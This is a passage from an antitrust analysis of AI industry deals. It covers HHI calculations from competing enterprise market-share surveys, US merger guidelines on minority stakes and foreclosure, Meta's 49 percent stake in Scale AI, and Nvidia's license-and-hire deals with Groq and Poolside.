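All these calculations need market shares, and published estimates of the AI developers' shares disagree widely. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures produces some of the most detailed figures on business customers, and it is an investor in Anthropic, which leads its rankings.

Menlo Ventures (2025) measured usage by asking companies how much of their working AI ran on each developer's models. In mid-2025, Anthropic had 32 percent, OpenAI 25, Google 20, Meta 9 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 1. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) instead measured each developer's share of companies' spending on models through APIs. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 55 percent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31, while Google's fell from 21 to 9. The later report draws on a September 2026 survey of nearly 400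 US business decision-makers, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026).

Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a different kind of share, based on which platform companies mainly used to build and coordinate AI agents. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed the companies in August 2026. Of the 162 that named a main platform, 53 chose OpenAI's, 39 Google's and 18 Anthropic's.

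The table shows the HHI on each measure. The low figure assumes that many tiny firms make up the unlisted remainder. The high figure for Menlo's data assigns the remainder to a single firm. For VentureBeat's data, it assumes that no unlisted platform was more popular than Anthropic's. The last two columns show how much a merger of Google and Anthropic and a silent 14 percent stake would each add to the HHI.

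| Measure | HHI | Google–Anthropic merger | Silent 14% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage, mid-2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 2,131–2,300 | 1,280 | 90 |
| API spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 2,770–2,914 | 1,680 | 118 |
| API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 4,067–4,092 | 990 | 69 |
| Main agent platform, August 2026 (Marshall) | 1,773–2,118 | 535 | 37 |

The US agencies would presume a full merger unlawful whichever survey they used. On every line, the HHI rises by at least five times the US threshold of 100, and either the HHI exceeds 1,800 or the combined share exceeds 30 percent.

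The outcome for the silent stake depends on whether market share is measured by usage or spending. The stake adds 90 points to the index on Menlo's usage figures and 118 on its spending figures for the same year, though the months between the two surveys may explain part of the gap. By 2026, the increase had fallen to 69 points because Google had lost so much market share, even though the market's HHI rose by more than 1,100 points over the same year. A stake can therefore become less worrying while the market becomes much more concentrated.

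Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, also surveyed large companies. Its *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI at about 56 percent of their spending on models, roughly double Menlo's figure for 2025. If that is right, Google and Anthropic together had at most 44 percent, and a silent 14 percent stake could have added no more than 68 points to the index. In each survey, the leading company is one that the surveying firm has invested in. Different samples could explain this without any bias, but an agency should not rest a close case on either survey.

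Some widely quoted figures are not market shares. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. These percentages overlap because many companies pay more than one developer, so the sum of their squares would be meaningless. They also count small and large customers equally, although 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn in Ramp's data.

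Data from a single sales channel can also mislead. On 30 November 2026, Google's models attracted more spending than Anthropic's on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Only weeks earlier, Menlo's survey had put Anthropic's share of API spending at six times Google's. OpenRouter's users may have unusual preferences, and one day's sales are a poor basis for an index.

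### How far the market definition moves the index

Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to assign a market share because they account for 4 percent of spending but 19 percent of usage in Menlo's 2026 data. The gap exists because open models charge less. 岳 gives their average price as $0.13 per million tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure usage, against about $0.70 for closed models.

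Suppose an analyst includes open models and measures the market by tokens. If the closed developers divide the other 81 percent of usage in the same proportions as they divide spending, the HHI is about 3,050, a quarter lower than the 2026 figure based on spending. Anthropic's share falls from 55 to 46 percent. This assumption is rough because developers charge different prices.

A separate market for open models would be as concentrated as the main one. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, receives 61 percent of US companies' spending on open models, followed by DeepSeek with 15 percent, GLM with 11, Meta's Llama with 7 and Alibaba's Qwen with 3. These shares give an HHI of at least 4,125. Anthropic is not on the list, so on these figures a deal between Google and Anthropic would not change the open-model index.

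A regulator could also define markets by task. Businesses spend $34 billion a year on AI coding tools, and two companies hold 70 percent of that market (Rojas 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). One of them has more than half, so those two shares alone produce an HHI of at least 2,900. For consumers, the relevant products are chatbots and AI search. ChatGPT dominated British chatbot traffic when the CMA examined it in 2024, but SimilarWeb's data now show use spreading to other products (Constantin 2026, *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*).

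When shares are this hard to measure, the US agencies may count the significant competitors instead of calculating an HHI, under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. Menlo's spending data would put that count at two or three. Counting would help with a merger, which reduces the number by one, but a minority stake would not change it.

### Guideline 11 and partial ownership

The 2023 American guidelines cover minority stakes separately, in the Department of Justice's *Guideline 11*. The agencies are concerned about both cross-ownership, in which a firm holds a non-controlling stake in a competitor, and common ownership, in which one investor holds such stakes in several competing firms. They generally look for three effects, two of which the modified HHI can reflect.

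A stake may let the investor influence how the target competes, for instance by appointing directors or affecting its budget. The modified HHI represents this influence with w₂₁. The agencies add that even a non-voting interest may sometimes let its holder prevent, delay or discourage a competitive move, which is a reason not to set w₂₁ to zero for every stake without votes.

A stake may also weaken the investor's incentive to compete, which the index represents through w₁₂. The agencies give the example of a firm that decides not to develop a new feature because the feature would take sales from a rival it partly owns. They say this can happen even if the investor has no influence over the rival, so Google's lack of votes would not remove the concern.

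The remaining effect is access to a competitor's secrets. An investor that learns a developer's prices or plans can copy them, or respond before they reach the market. The modified HHI has no term for this, and a 1 percent stake with access to board papers might do more harm in this way than a silent 14 percent stake.

The guideline contains no HHI level, minimum percentage or presumption. Partial acquisitions face the same legal standard as any other acquisition. In support, the agencies cite a 1957 Supreme Court decision against the chemical company du Pont and a 1967 decision in which the Court identified possible concerns about a 20 percent investment. Neither decision requires an investor to have control before the law applies. An agency could therefore challenge a silent stake, but it would have to prove the likely harm with evidence about the particular firms. The modified HHI could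 support such a case, but the defendants would certainly attack its assumptions about control.

### The dispute over airline ticket prices

The best-known test of the modified HHI concerns American airlines. Large asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard hold shares in several airlines that compete on the same routes. In *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, first released as a working paper in 2015, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu calculated the index for each route and compared its changes with changes in ticket prices. They found that fares were about 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been without common ownership.

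They also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another asset manager. The purchase changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares, and it affected some routes more than others. Prices rose more on the routes where it had increased common ownership, which is better evidence than a simple correlation.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the data in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The added term in the modified HHI combines market shares with ownership and control. They found that its correlation with prices came from the market shares, not from ownership and control. Market shares and prices can move together for many reasons unrelated to common ownership. For example, if an airline cuts its flights on a route, its rivals' shares change and fares may rise, even though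 no investor has bought or sold anything. Azar and his co-authors dispute the critique.

The same problem could easily arise with the AI figures. In Menlo's spending data, the term for a silent 14 percent stake fell from 118 to 69 in one year, although the assumed stake did not change. An economist who compared those numbers with AI prices would mostly be studying Google's loss of customers. Reviewing a single deal avoids part of this problem because the analyst holds market shares at their pre-deal levels and changes only the ownership.

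O'Brien, one of the formula's inventors, has also criticized how others have used it. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien, 2019) argues that the empirical work behind the debate is "not well tethered to economic theory" and that economists have not settled how ownership translates into control. *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019), a presentation published by the New York State Bar Association, likewise acknowledges, "We do not know very well how to measure control."

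The European Commission took common ownership into account in its 2017 review of the merger between the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. It concluded that market shares and the HHI were likely to understate concentration in the industry because competing companies shared institutional shareholders. The Commission treated this as one element of its assessment and did not set a threshold for the modified index.

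The airline dispute matters more for investors with stakes in two developers than for a developer with a stake in a rival, like Google. An asset manager can affect fares only by influencing the people who run the airlines, and researchers disagree about whether it can. Google runs Gemini itself, so calculating its silent term requires only the size of its stake in Anthropic and the two companies' market shares, not an assumption about its influence over Anthropic. The managers who set Gemini's prices may still not care about gains on Google's investments, since their targets may depend only on Gemini's own sales.

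The silent term is defensible as a screen for deciding when to ask questions, provided that the analyst calculates it with several measures of market share. It would be hard to defend as a presumption of illegality when the same stake comes out above 100 points using one survey and below 100 using another. The terms for control are even less reliable. With the same 14 percent stake, they can raise the total from 84 to over 4,000, so an agency that uses them should publish the whole range and explain which part the evidence on votes, vetoes and contracts supports.

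Salop and O'Brien's framework also offers a measure that suits AI models better because it does not treat them as identical products. When a firm raises its price, it loses some customers, and the price pressure index accounts for the share who would go to a company it partly owns. Azar and Tzanaki, in *Common Ownership and Merger Control Enforcement*, consider such measures alongside modified concentration indices. Suppose that 40 percent of the customers leaving Gemini would choose Claude, that the two charge the same price, and that Anthropic earns a margin of 60 percent. A silent 14 percent stake in Anthropic would then affect Google's pricing as if Google's costs had risen by 0.14 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 3.4 percent of the price. These inputs are invented, but an agency could estimate the real ones from customer records and the companies' accounts without first defining the market for AI models.

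## Meta's 49 percent stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run an AI laboratory at Meta. Scale organizes large numbers of people to label data, which means writing, sorting and grading the examples that developers use to train models. Its customers included Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, which compete with Meta in AI and now had to decide whether they could still trust a supplier that Meta partly owned. The deal left the HHI unchanged because Meta and Scale sold different things.

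### What Meta bought

Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, put the investment at $14.35 billion and Scale's value at more than $29 billion. Scale's value had about doubled in a year, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. Axios reported in *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) that Meta's shares carry no votes. Meta also agreed to buy much more of Scale's data services, and Wang kept his seat on Scale's board.

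Meta (2025) recorded $13.79 billion of the price as an equity investment in its accounts for June 2025 and said it did not have "significant influence" over Scale's operations. Significant influence is an accounting test. A competition authority would make its own assessment and could also consider Wang's board seat and Meta's purchases from Scale.

### Why the change in HHI is zero

Analysts calculate the HHI within one market at a time, and the American thresholds apply to mergers between competitors (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In mid-2025, Meta had 9 percent of business usage of AI models, by Menlo Ventures' count, and Scale had none, so the change in HHI is 2 × 9 × 0, or zero. If Scale had 40 percent of the data labeling market and Meta sold no labeling, the change there would be 2 × 0 × 40, also zero.

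The HHI would not have changed even if Meta had bought all of Scale. The modified HHI does not change either, because each term it adds for ownership or control includes the product of two firms' shares in the same market, and one of those shares is zero.

Scale also builds AI applications for companies and governments, so its business may overlap slightly with Meta's. If Scale had 1 percent of such a market and Meta had 5 percent, a full merger would add 10 points to the index. The increase could be larger if an analyst counted the labeling that developers do for themselves. If Meta's own teams did 3 percent of all labeling and Scale did 20 percent, a full merger would add 120 points, which is above the American threshold of 100. These shares are invented, and neither figure would measure the risk to Google or OpenAI as Scale's customers.

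The HHI can fall after such a deal. Suppose Scale has 40 percent of the labeling market and six rivals have 10 percent each, for an HHI of 2,200. If customers stop trusting Scale and move half of its business to the six rivals, split evenly, the HHI drops to 1,467. The market now looks much less concentrated, although those customers have given up the supplier they preferred.

### Ability and incentive

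Officials assess foreclosure by asking whether a firm could limit its rivals' access to something they need, and whether it would profit from doing so. The most obvious method is refusing to supply them, but a supplier could also charge rivals more, deliver late or assign its best workers to a favored customer.

Suppose a rival developer buys $200 million of labeling from Scale in a year. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* reports that Google had planned to spend about that much in 2025. Suppose also that Scale earns a $50 million profit on this work, and that turning the rival away would weaken the rival's models enough to bring Meta $30 million of extra profit. The profit figures are invented.

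| Who decides whether Scale supplies the rival | Loss the decision-maker counts | Gain it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale's managers, acting only for Scale | $50 million | $0 | Supply |
| Meta, owning all of Scale | $50 million | $30 million | Supply |
| Meta, owning 49% and controlling Scale | $24.5 million | $30 million | Refuse |

With control of Scale but only 49 percent of its equity, Meta would turn away a rival that it would keep as a customer if it owned the whole company, because Scale's other shareholders would bear the rest of the loss. But Meta's shares carry no votes. If Scale's managers act only in Scale's interest, the first row applies and they keep supplying the rival.

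Meta might still have some influence as a customer, because its large orders could take up capacity that Scale would otherwise offer to other customers. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reports that the deal gives Meta priority access to Scale's data operations. In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), Jason Droege, Scale's interim chief executive, denied that Meta had any "preferential access". An authority could settle the point by reading the contract.

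Meta also probably would not gain much from weakening a rival's sales to businesses. Menlo's 2026 data imply that Meta's Llama models received about 0.3 percent of US companies' spending on models. Most customers leaving a weakened Google would probably have chosen OpenAI or Anthropic. However, Meta earned 98 percent of its revenue from advertising in the quarter of the deal, so its potential gains from better AI lie mostly outside the market that Menlo measures.

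The stake could also have a benefit. When Meta buys $100 of labeling that costs Scale $75 to provide, Meta's shares entitle it to 49 percent of the $25 profit, so its effective price falls to $87.75. The lower price gives Meta a reason to buy more data and improve its models. Economists call this a reduction in double marginalization, the stacking of one firm's profit margin on another's. The US agencies would ask whether an ordinary supply contract could achieve the same saving.

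### The 50 percent indicator in Guideline 5

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 5*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, explains how the American agencies assess foreclosure. The agencies consider whether rivals have good substitutes for the input, how much they need it, how much they matter to competition, and how closely they compete with the merged firm. The more closely they compete, the more the merged firm can gain by limiting their access to the input.

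The agencies also use a "foreclosure share", the share of the input market to which the merged firm could limit access. If that share exceeds 50 percent, they generally infer that the firm has or is approaching monopoly power over the input, unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the input is also important to competition, they consider this enough to show that the firm can weaken its rivals, but they still have to consider whether it would have an incentive to do so.

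The foreclosure share depends on the supplier's position alone, so it can be high even when the change in HHI is zero. In their draft guidelines, the agencies had gone further and presumed a merger illegal if one firm had more than 50 percent of an input that its rivals used. They dropped that presumption from the final text, according to PYMNTS (2024).

Scale's share of the labeling market may have been below 50 percent. Its revenue was $870 million in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta to pay ~$15B for 49% stake in Scale AI* (2025). Even if all of that came from labeling, Scale had at least half of the market only if its rivals together sold no more than $870 million. A lower share would not rule out a case, because the agencies say that a merger below 50 percent can still harm competition if the input is important enough.

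### Access to competitors' plans

A labeling company can learn a great deal about its customers' unreleased models. Sacra says that developers hand over model outputs, safety data and the criteria they use to grade answers. A competitor could use this material to work out which abilities a developer was trying to improve.

Under Guideline 5, such access can harm competition even if the supplier keeps serving everyone. A developer may invest less in a new feature if it expects a competitor to learn about the feature early. It may also switch to a supplier it likes less, which could make its products worse or more expensive.

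Scale tried to reassure its customers within a week. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised that Scale would not give Meta access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. They said that Wang would take no part in daily operations and that Scale's conflict-of-interest rules included recusal. These promises were specific, and Scale had a strong commercial reason to keep them. But recusal limits only what Wang learns in future, and he presumably already knew a good deal about customers' work because he had run Scale until that month.

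### Scale after the deal

Google, Scale's largest customer, cut ties with the company, as did many others, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Public Citizen's *FTC Should Investigate Meta-Scale AI Deal*, a letter from twelve advocacy groups, cites news reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI also ended their work with Scale.

Some of these breaks may have been partial or temporary. In *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, Faisal (2026) writes that several customers "paused" their business, and names OpenAI and Google among the developers that Scale's frontier data team helps.

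Scale dismissed 200 employees in July 2025, about 14 percent of its workforce, and ended work with 500 contractors. By these figures, about 1,200 employees remained. Faisal puts the number at roughly 1,300 in mid-2026, so Scale had stopped shrinking by then. But it cut dozens more jobs from the frontier data team in December 2026.

The loss of revenue is harder to measure. Before the deal, Scale expected more than $2 billion in revenue in 2025, according to TBPN Digest. Its target for 2026 is more than $1 billion, according to Faisal. That is perhaps half of what it had expected for 2025, but more than it earned in 2024. The deal may not explain the whole shortfall, because the largest developers have also been doing more of their data work themselves.

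Scale has moved toward building AI applications, a business it started long before the deal, according to an open letter by Droege. In July 2026, it appointed Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its permanent chief executive. Its applications business was then on course to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026).

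Meta has not publicly written down its stake in Scale. Meta (2026) reported $624 million of cumulative write-downs on this class of investments in March 2026, the same as before the deal. This is weak evidence that Scale is healthy, because the shares have no market price and Meta itself must judge whether their value has fallen.

### Did competition suffer?

The departures suggest that Scale could not have locked in its customers. If Google could move its work within months, it had other suppliers or could do the work itself, so a threat to cut it off would have had little effect. Meta also lost from the departures, since it owned 49 percent of a shrinking business. This makes it less likely that Meta bought the stake to foreclose rivals, and more likely that it mainly wanted Wang and a secure supply of data.

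The departures also show why a supplier might be afraid to foreclose. In Guideline 5, the agencies say they give little weight to speculative claims that a firm would refrain from foreclosure to protect its reputation. Scale's reputation did suffer, before anyone had shown that it had treated a customer badly.

However, the departures may themselves be a sign of harm. Under Guideline 5, switching to a less suitable supplier as a precaution can weaken competition, whatever the merged firm intends. Scale's customers had presumably chosen it because they thought it better or cheaper than the alternatives, and they left because its ownership had changed.

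The two views imply different outcomes for Scale's former customers. If switching was easy, they should have paid about the same for data of similar quality, with little delay. If it was hard, they should have paid more or their training work should have slowed. The customers' own sales are a poor substitute for this evidence. OpenAI and Google had both reportedly left Scale, but in Menlo's surveys OpenAI's share of business spending on models rose between 2025 and 2026 while Google's fell sharply.

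It is also unclear how much rival suppliers gained. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reports that Google and OpenAI were looking for other suppliers, but they may have given some of the work to their own staff. Large gains by rivals would show that customers had alternatives, though not that the alternatives were as good as Scale.

The evidence supports a claim of disruption better than a claim of foreclosure. Scale's customers lost a neutral supplier, but they do not seem to have lost access to labeled data. A competition authority that obtained the customers' contracts and internal documents could reach a firmer conclusion.

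### The requests for an investigation

No competition authority has announced a review of the deal. Meta did not have to notify the US agencies because its shares in Scale carry no votes, but the agencies could still have investigated, as Godoy explained at the time in *Meta's US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships*. CNBC reported that Meta chose the structure to avoid the regulatory risks of a full acquisition, according to The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025).

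The twelve advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate what they called a de facto vertical merger, meaning one between a supplier and its customer. They said Meta had stayed just below a 50 percent threshold for mandatory reporting. They misread the rule, which counts only voting shares. Their concerns about access to Scale's services and its customers' secrets do not depend on that mistake.

On 4 February 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal asked the FTC and the Department of Justice to scrutinize Meta's deal with Scale, Google's with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq. They wanted the agencies to "block or reverse" any that broke antitrust law. The FTC's chairman had said in January that the agency would look into acqui-hires. The senators listed earlier federal inquiries into deals involving Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, but none into Scale.

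The senators also cited a federal rule that requires officials to disregard any device companies use to avoid having to notify a deal, and to look at the deal's substance. To use the rule against Meta, the FTC would have to show that Meta had in substance acquired something notifiable, such as voting shares. Wang's board seat and the supply contract might help the FTC's case, but Scale's other shareholders still hold all the votes.

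The agencies could sue without relying on the notification rules. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) points out that Section 7 of the Clayton Act, on acquisitions, and Section 8, on shared directors, let them examine deals that give no control, though they rarely do so. Section 7 covers harm to a supplier's customers. Section 8 fits less well because it applies only when the two companies compete, and Meta did not sell data labeling. Wang's positions at both companies could become a problem under Section 8 if Scale's growing applications business starts to compete with Meta's.

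## Nvidia's license-and-hire deals with Groq and Poolside

On 24 December 2025, Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips, and hired its founder, its president and other employees. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, so this deal, unlike Meta's with Scale, was between competitors. But Groq was so small that even an outright purchase might not have raised the HHI enough to trigger the American structural presumption.

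### Three deals with a similar structure

Groq's chips do only inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer users' requests. Nvidia mainly sells graphics processing units (GPUs), general-purpose chips that developers use both to train models and to run them. Nvidia paid $13.0 billion when the Groq deal closed and agreed to pay another $4 billion within a year, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

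Press reports at the time put the price at $20 billion, while Nvidia's audited accounts show $17 billion. The difference may depend on whether the figure includes the cost of hiring the staff, according to TNW's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, but neither company has explained it. The $17 billion figure is the better one for what Nvidia owed Groq itself, because it is audited.

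Nvidia had made a smaller deal of this kind in September 2025 with Enfabrica, which designs chips that connect large numbers of GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia drops a cool $900 million on Enfabrica tech* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia paid more than $900 million to license Enfabrica's technology and hire its chief executive and some colleagues. Nvidia had invested in Enfabrica two years earlier.

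In the summer of 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside, a developer of coding agents and open models, $6 billion to license the software Poolside used to build its models, and to offer jobs to 109 of its staff. TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* describes a letter to Poolside's investors that gives these terms. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1 billion in the remaining company at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. That would buy about 7.7 percent of the company if nobody else invested, on top of any shares Nvidia already held.

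| | Enfabrica | Groq | Poolside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| Business | Chips that connect GPUs | Inference chips | Coding agents and open models |
| Price | Over $900 million | $17 billion or $20 billion | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment |
| Staff | Chief executive and others | Founder, president and others | Offers to 109 people; the three founders stay |
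| License | Non-exclusive | Non-exclusive | Non-exclusive |

### What the start-ups could still do

Groq said it would remain independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep running GroqCloud, the service through which customers use its chips. Nvidia reported that it had bought none of Groq's equity, existing products or customer contracts. Groq could therefore still serve its customers and license its designs to another chipmaker.

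It would have to do so without many of the people who created those designs. TNW reports that Groq has sought $650 million to rebuild, and that it raised money at a $3.5 billion valuation in a round that Nvidia joined. TNW's two articles differ on whether that round came before or after the deal. The more detailed one places it several months after, which would mean investors valued the remaining company at about a fifth of what Nvidia agreed to pay for the license and the staff.

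Poolside can also license its software to others, but it may have few engineers left to improve it. Its chief executive, Eiso Kant, had recently said that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers worked on its model, and Nvidia made 109 job offers. Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027, and its founders have not said what the company will do next. Enfabrica also continued to operate, according to TNW, which gives no details of its business since the deal.

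### When a license or a hire counts as an acquisition

Premerger notification covers purchases of assets as well as voting shares, and a license may count as an asset purchase, depending on what the owner gives up. An exclusive license that bars even the owner from using the technology or licensing it to anyone else is much like a sale. The agencies treat it as an acquisition, which the parties must report if it is large enough. Under a non-exclusive license, the owner keeps both rights, so the parties ordinarily have nothing to report.

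Hiring is harder to classify because a company does not own its employees, and no US rule sets a number of recruits above which hiring becomes an acquisition. British and German officials treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger in substance, but the US agencies have not adopted a comparable test.

Licensing a company's technology and hiring its staff can matter more together than either does alone. Groq may license its designs to other companies, but an engineer who works full-time for Nvidia cannot also work for Groq. In a letter to Nvidia published on 19 March, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal similarly argued that Groq's technology would be worth much less to other licensees once the people who could keep it up to date had left (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

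The senators again cited the federal rule that requires officials to disregard devices for avoiding notification. Their quotation replaces the rule's reference to the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act with "[antitrust law]", which makes the rule look broader than it is. The rule can establish that Nvidia should have filed, but not that the deal was illegal.

To use it, the government would have to prove Nvidia's motive as well as the deal's substance. The penalty would be small for a company of Nvidia's size. The Act allows fines of roughly $53,000 a day, or about $19 million a year, which is about 0.1 percent of $17 billion.

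Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans anticompetitive acquisitions, is a more serious threat because a court can order the buyer to undo the deal. In 2012, Bazaarvoice, which ran product reviews for online shops, bought its closest rival, PowerReviews, in a deal it did not have to report. The Department of Justice later sued and won in 2014, relying heavily on what Bazaarvoice's executives had written about eliminating a competitor. Bazaarvoice then had to sell PowerReviews.

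TNW argues that a case against Nvidia would be difficult because antitrust law generally looks at whether control of a company has changed, and a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. That test fits EU merger law better than section 7, which covers the purchase of any assets and does not require control. Courts have also read "assets" broadly. In *United States v. Columbia Pictures* (1960), a federal court treated an exclusive license to distribute films to television stations as an acquisition, although it found no violation.

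Nvidia's license is not exclusive, so the government would be asking a court to go further than that decision did. If the court refused, the government could still sue under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a monopolist from maintaining its position by excluding rivals and does not require an acquisition.

### The index for an outright purchase

Suppose Nvidia had bought Groq outright and notified the agencies. The senators put Nvidia's share of high-end data center GPUs at roughly 90 percent. That share contributes 8,100 points to the HHI, more than four times the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. But the presumption also requires the merger to raise the HHI by more than 100 points, even under its 30 percent test. Buying a firm with b percent of the market adds 2 × 90 × b, or 180b, points, so the presumption would apply only if Groq's share exceeded about 0.56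 percent.

The target share needed to trigger the presumption falls slowly as the buyer's market share rises. It is 1.67 percent for a buyer with 30 percent of the market and 1 percent for a buyer with half, and it never falls below 0.5 percent. A firm with almost the whole market could therefore buy every rival with less than 0.5 percent, one at a time, without triggering the presumption.

In the market for GPUs in personal computers, for example, the senators cite third-quarter 2025 shares of 92 percent for Nvidia, 7 percent for AMD and 1 percent for Intel, which give an HHI of 8,514. If Nvidia bought Intel's GPU business, the index would rise by 184, and the agencies would presume the deal unlawful even though Intel had only 1 percent of the market.

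There is no equally good figure for Groq, but Nvidia's revenue can be used to estimate the threshold in dollars. Nvidia (2026) reported data center revenue of $62.3 billion for the quarter in which it made the deal. If that was 90 percent of the market, a rival needed about $385 million in quarterly sales to have a 0.56 percent share. Three quarters later, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion, which raises the threshold to about $664 million. A rival at the threshold would have had to grow by more than 70 percent in nine months to stay there. These amounts are rough because Nvidia's data center revenue also includes networking equipment.

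If Groq had sales of, say, $500 million a year, its share on this basis would have been 0.18 percent, and the change in HHI would have been about 32. A narrower market could produce a very different result. In the table, only Nvidia's 90 percent share of high-end GPUs comes from a published estimate. Groq's share in that row is zero because its chips are not GPUs, and all the other shares are invented.

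| Market | Nvidia's share | Groq's share | Change in HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end data center GPUs | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| All AI chips for data centers | 90% | 0.18% | 32 |
| Inference chips | 70% | 1% | 140 |
| Chips for the fastest inference | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The senators say the market for inference chips is more competitive than the market for training chips. An agency that wanted the presumption would therefore have reason to choose a market in which Nvidia looked less dominant and Groq looked larger. To justify that choice, it would have to show that customers who need fast inference would not switch to ordinary GPUs if the price of specialized chips rose slightly.

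The index would have risen even less if Nvidia had bought Poolside. Both companies develop open models, but in Menlo Ventures' 2026 data, five other model families received 97 percent of US companies' spending on open models, so Nvidia and Poolside together had at most 3 percent. A merger would have added at most 4.5 points, and that much only if they had split the 3 percent equally.

A deal that raises the HHI by less than 100 points can still be unlawful. In 1964, the Supreme Court ruled against the aluminum producer Alcoa's purchase of Rome Cable. Alcoa had 27.8 percent of the market for aluminum conductor and Rome had 1.3 percent, so the deal raised the HHI by only 72 points. The Court stressed that Rome was an aggressive competitor with an effective research organization. That reasoning would suit a case about Groq, but judges have since become less willing to condemn a merger on market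 shares alone, so the government would need good evidence of what Groq was likely to achieve.

### Loss of a potential entrant

Three of the American merger guidelines address harms that can occur even when a merger changes the HHI only slightly. Guideline 4 concerns mergers that eliminate a potential entrant into a concentrated market. The agencies ask whether one of the firms had a reasonable probability of entering without the merger, and whether its entry was likely to make the market less concentrated or bring other significant benefits.

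Groq was already selling inference, so it was an actual rather than a potential competitor in that market. It might count as a potential entrant into training chips, but that argument is weak because Groq chose to build chips only for inference.

Nvidia is a better candidate. If specialized inference chips form their own market, Nvidia could have entered by designing one itself, and customers could have chosen between Groq's chips and Nvidia's. Instead, Nvidia announced a processor based on Groq's technology on 16 March 2026, less than three months after the deal. Internal plans for a similar chip would support this theory, which would probably fail without them. The FTC lost a case of this kind in 2023, when it could not persuade a judge that Meta would have built its own virtual reality fitness app if it had been unable to buy one.

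### Entrenchment of a dominant firm

Guideline 6 fits the Groq deal more closely. The agencies first ask whether a firm has a dominant position, shown either by direct evidence or by market shares that indicate lasting market power. They then ask whether the merger would entrench that position, for instance by removing a nascent threat. Under the guideline, a new firm may be most dangerous to a dominant one when it starts by serving a narrow group of customers or offering only part of what the dominant firm sells. The guideline sets no minimum market share for the target.

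Groq matches this description. Its chips performed one function of Nvidia's GPUs, and it said they could run language models with as little as a tenth of the energy. One of its investors said customers found the chips much faster and cheaper than anything from Nvidia. Both the company and the investor had an interest in praising the chips, so a court would give more weight to customers' tests and orders.

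The senators cite OpenAI as one such customer. It had reportedly considered Groq's chips for some inference tasks, but its talks with Groq ended after the Nvidia deal, and it later agreed to use three gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. This is more direct evidence of lost competition than any market share. But the account of the talks rests on unnamed sources, and OpenAI might have chosen Nvidia anyway.

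The price is more ambiguous evidence. Nvidia may have paid $17 billion because Groq's designs and engineers were worth more to a company that could make and sell chips on a much larger scale. It may also have paid to protect its profits. Nvidia's operating income in the financial year of the deal was $130 billion. If Groq had a one-in-ten chance of reducing that by a quarter for five years, the expected loss was about $16 billion, nearly the price of the deal. This scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why a dominant firm might pay more for a rival than the rival could earn on its own.

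Nvidia soon built a product with the licensed technology, which is good evidence against the charge that it wanted to bury it. Customers may get faster inference from Nvidia than they would have without the deal, but they still lose a supplier that might have forced Nvidia to lower its prices.

Proving what Groq would have become may get harder with time. In November 2025, a federal judge ruled for Meta in the FTC's case over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, more than a decade after the Instagram deal. The judge found that the FTC had not proved that Meta still held a monopoly, because competitors such as TikTok had changed the market. An early case depends on forecasts about a young company, but if the agency waits, it may have to prove dominance in a market that has changed a lot since the deal.

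### A series of small deals
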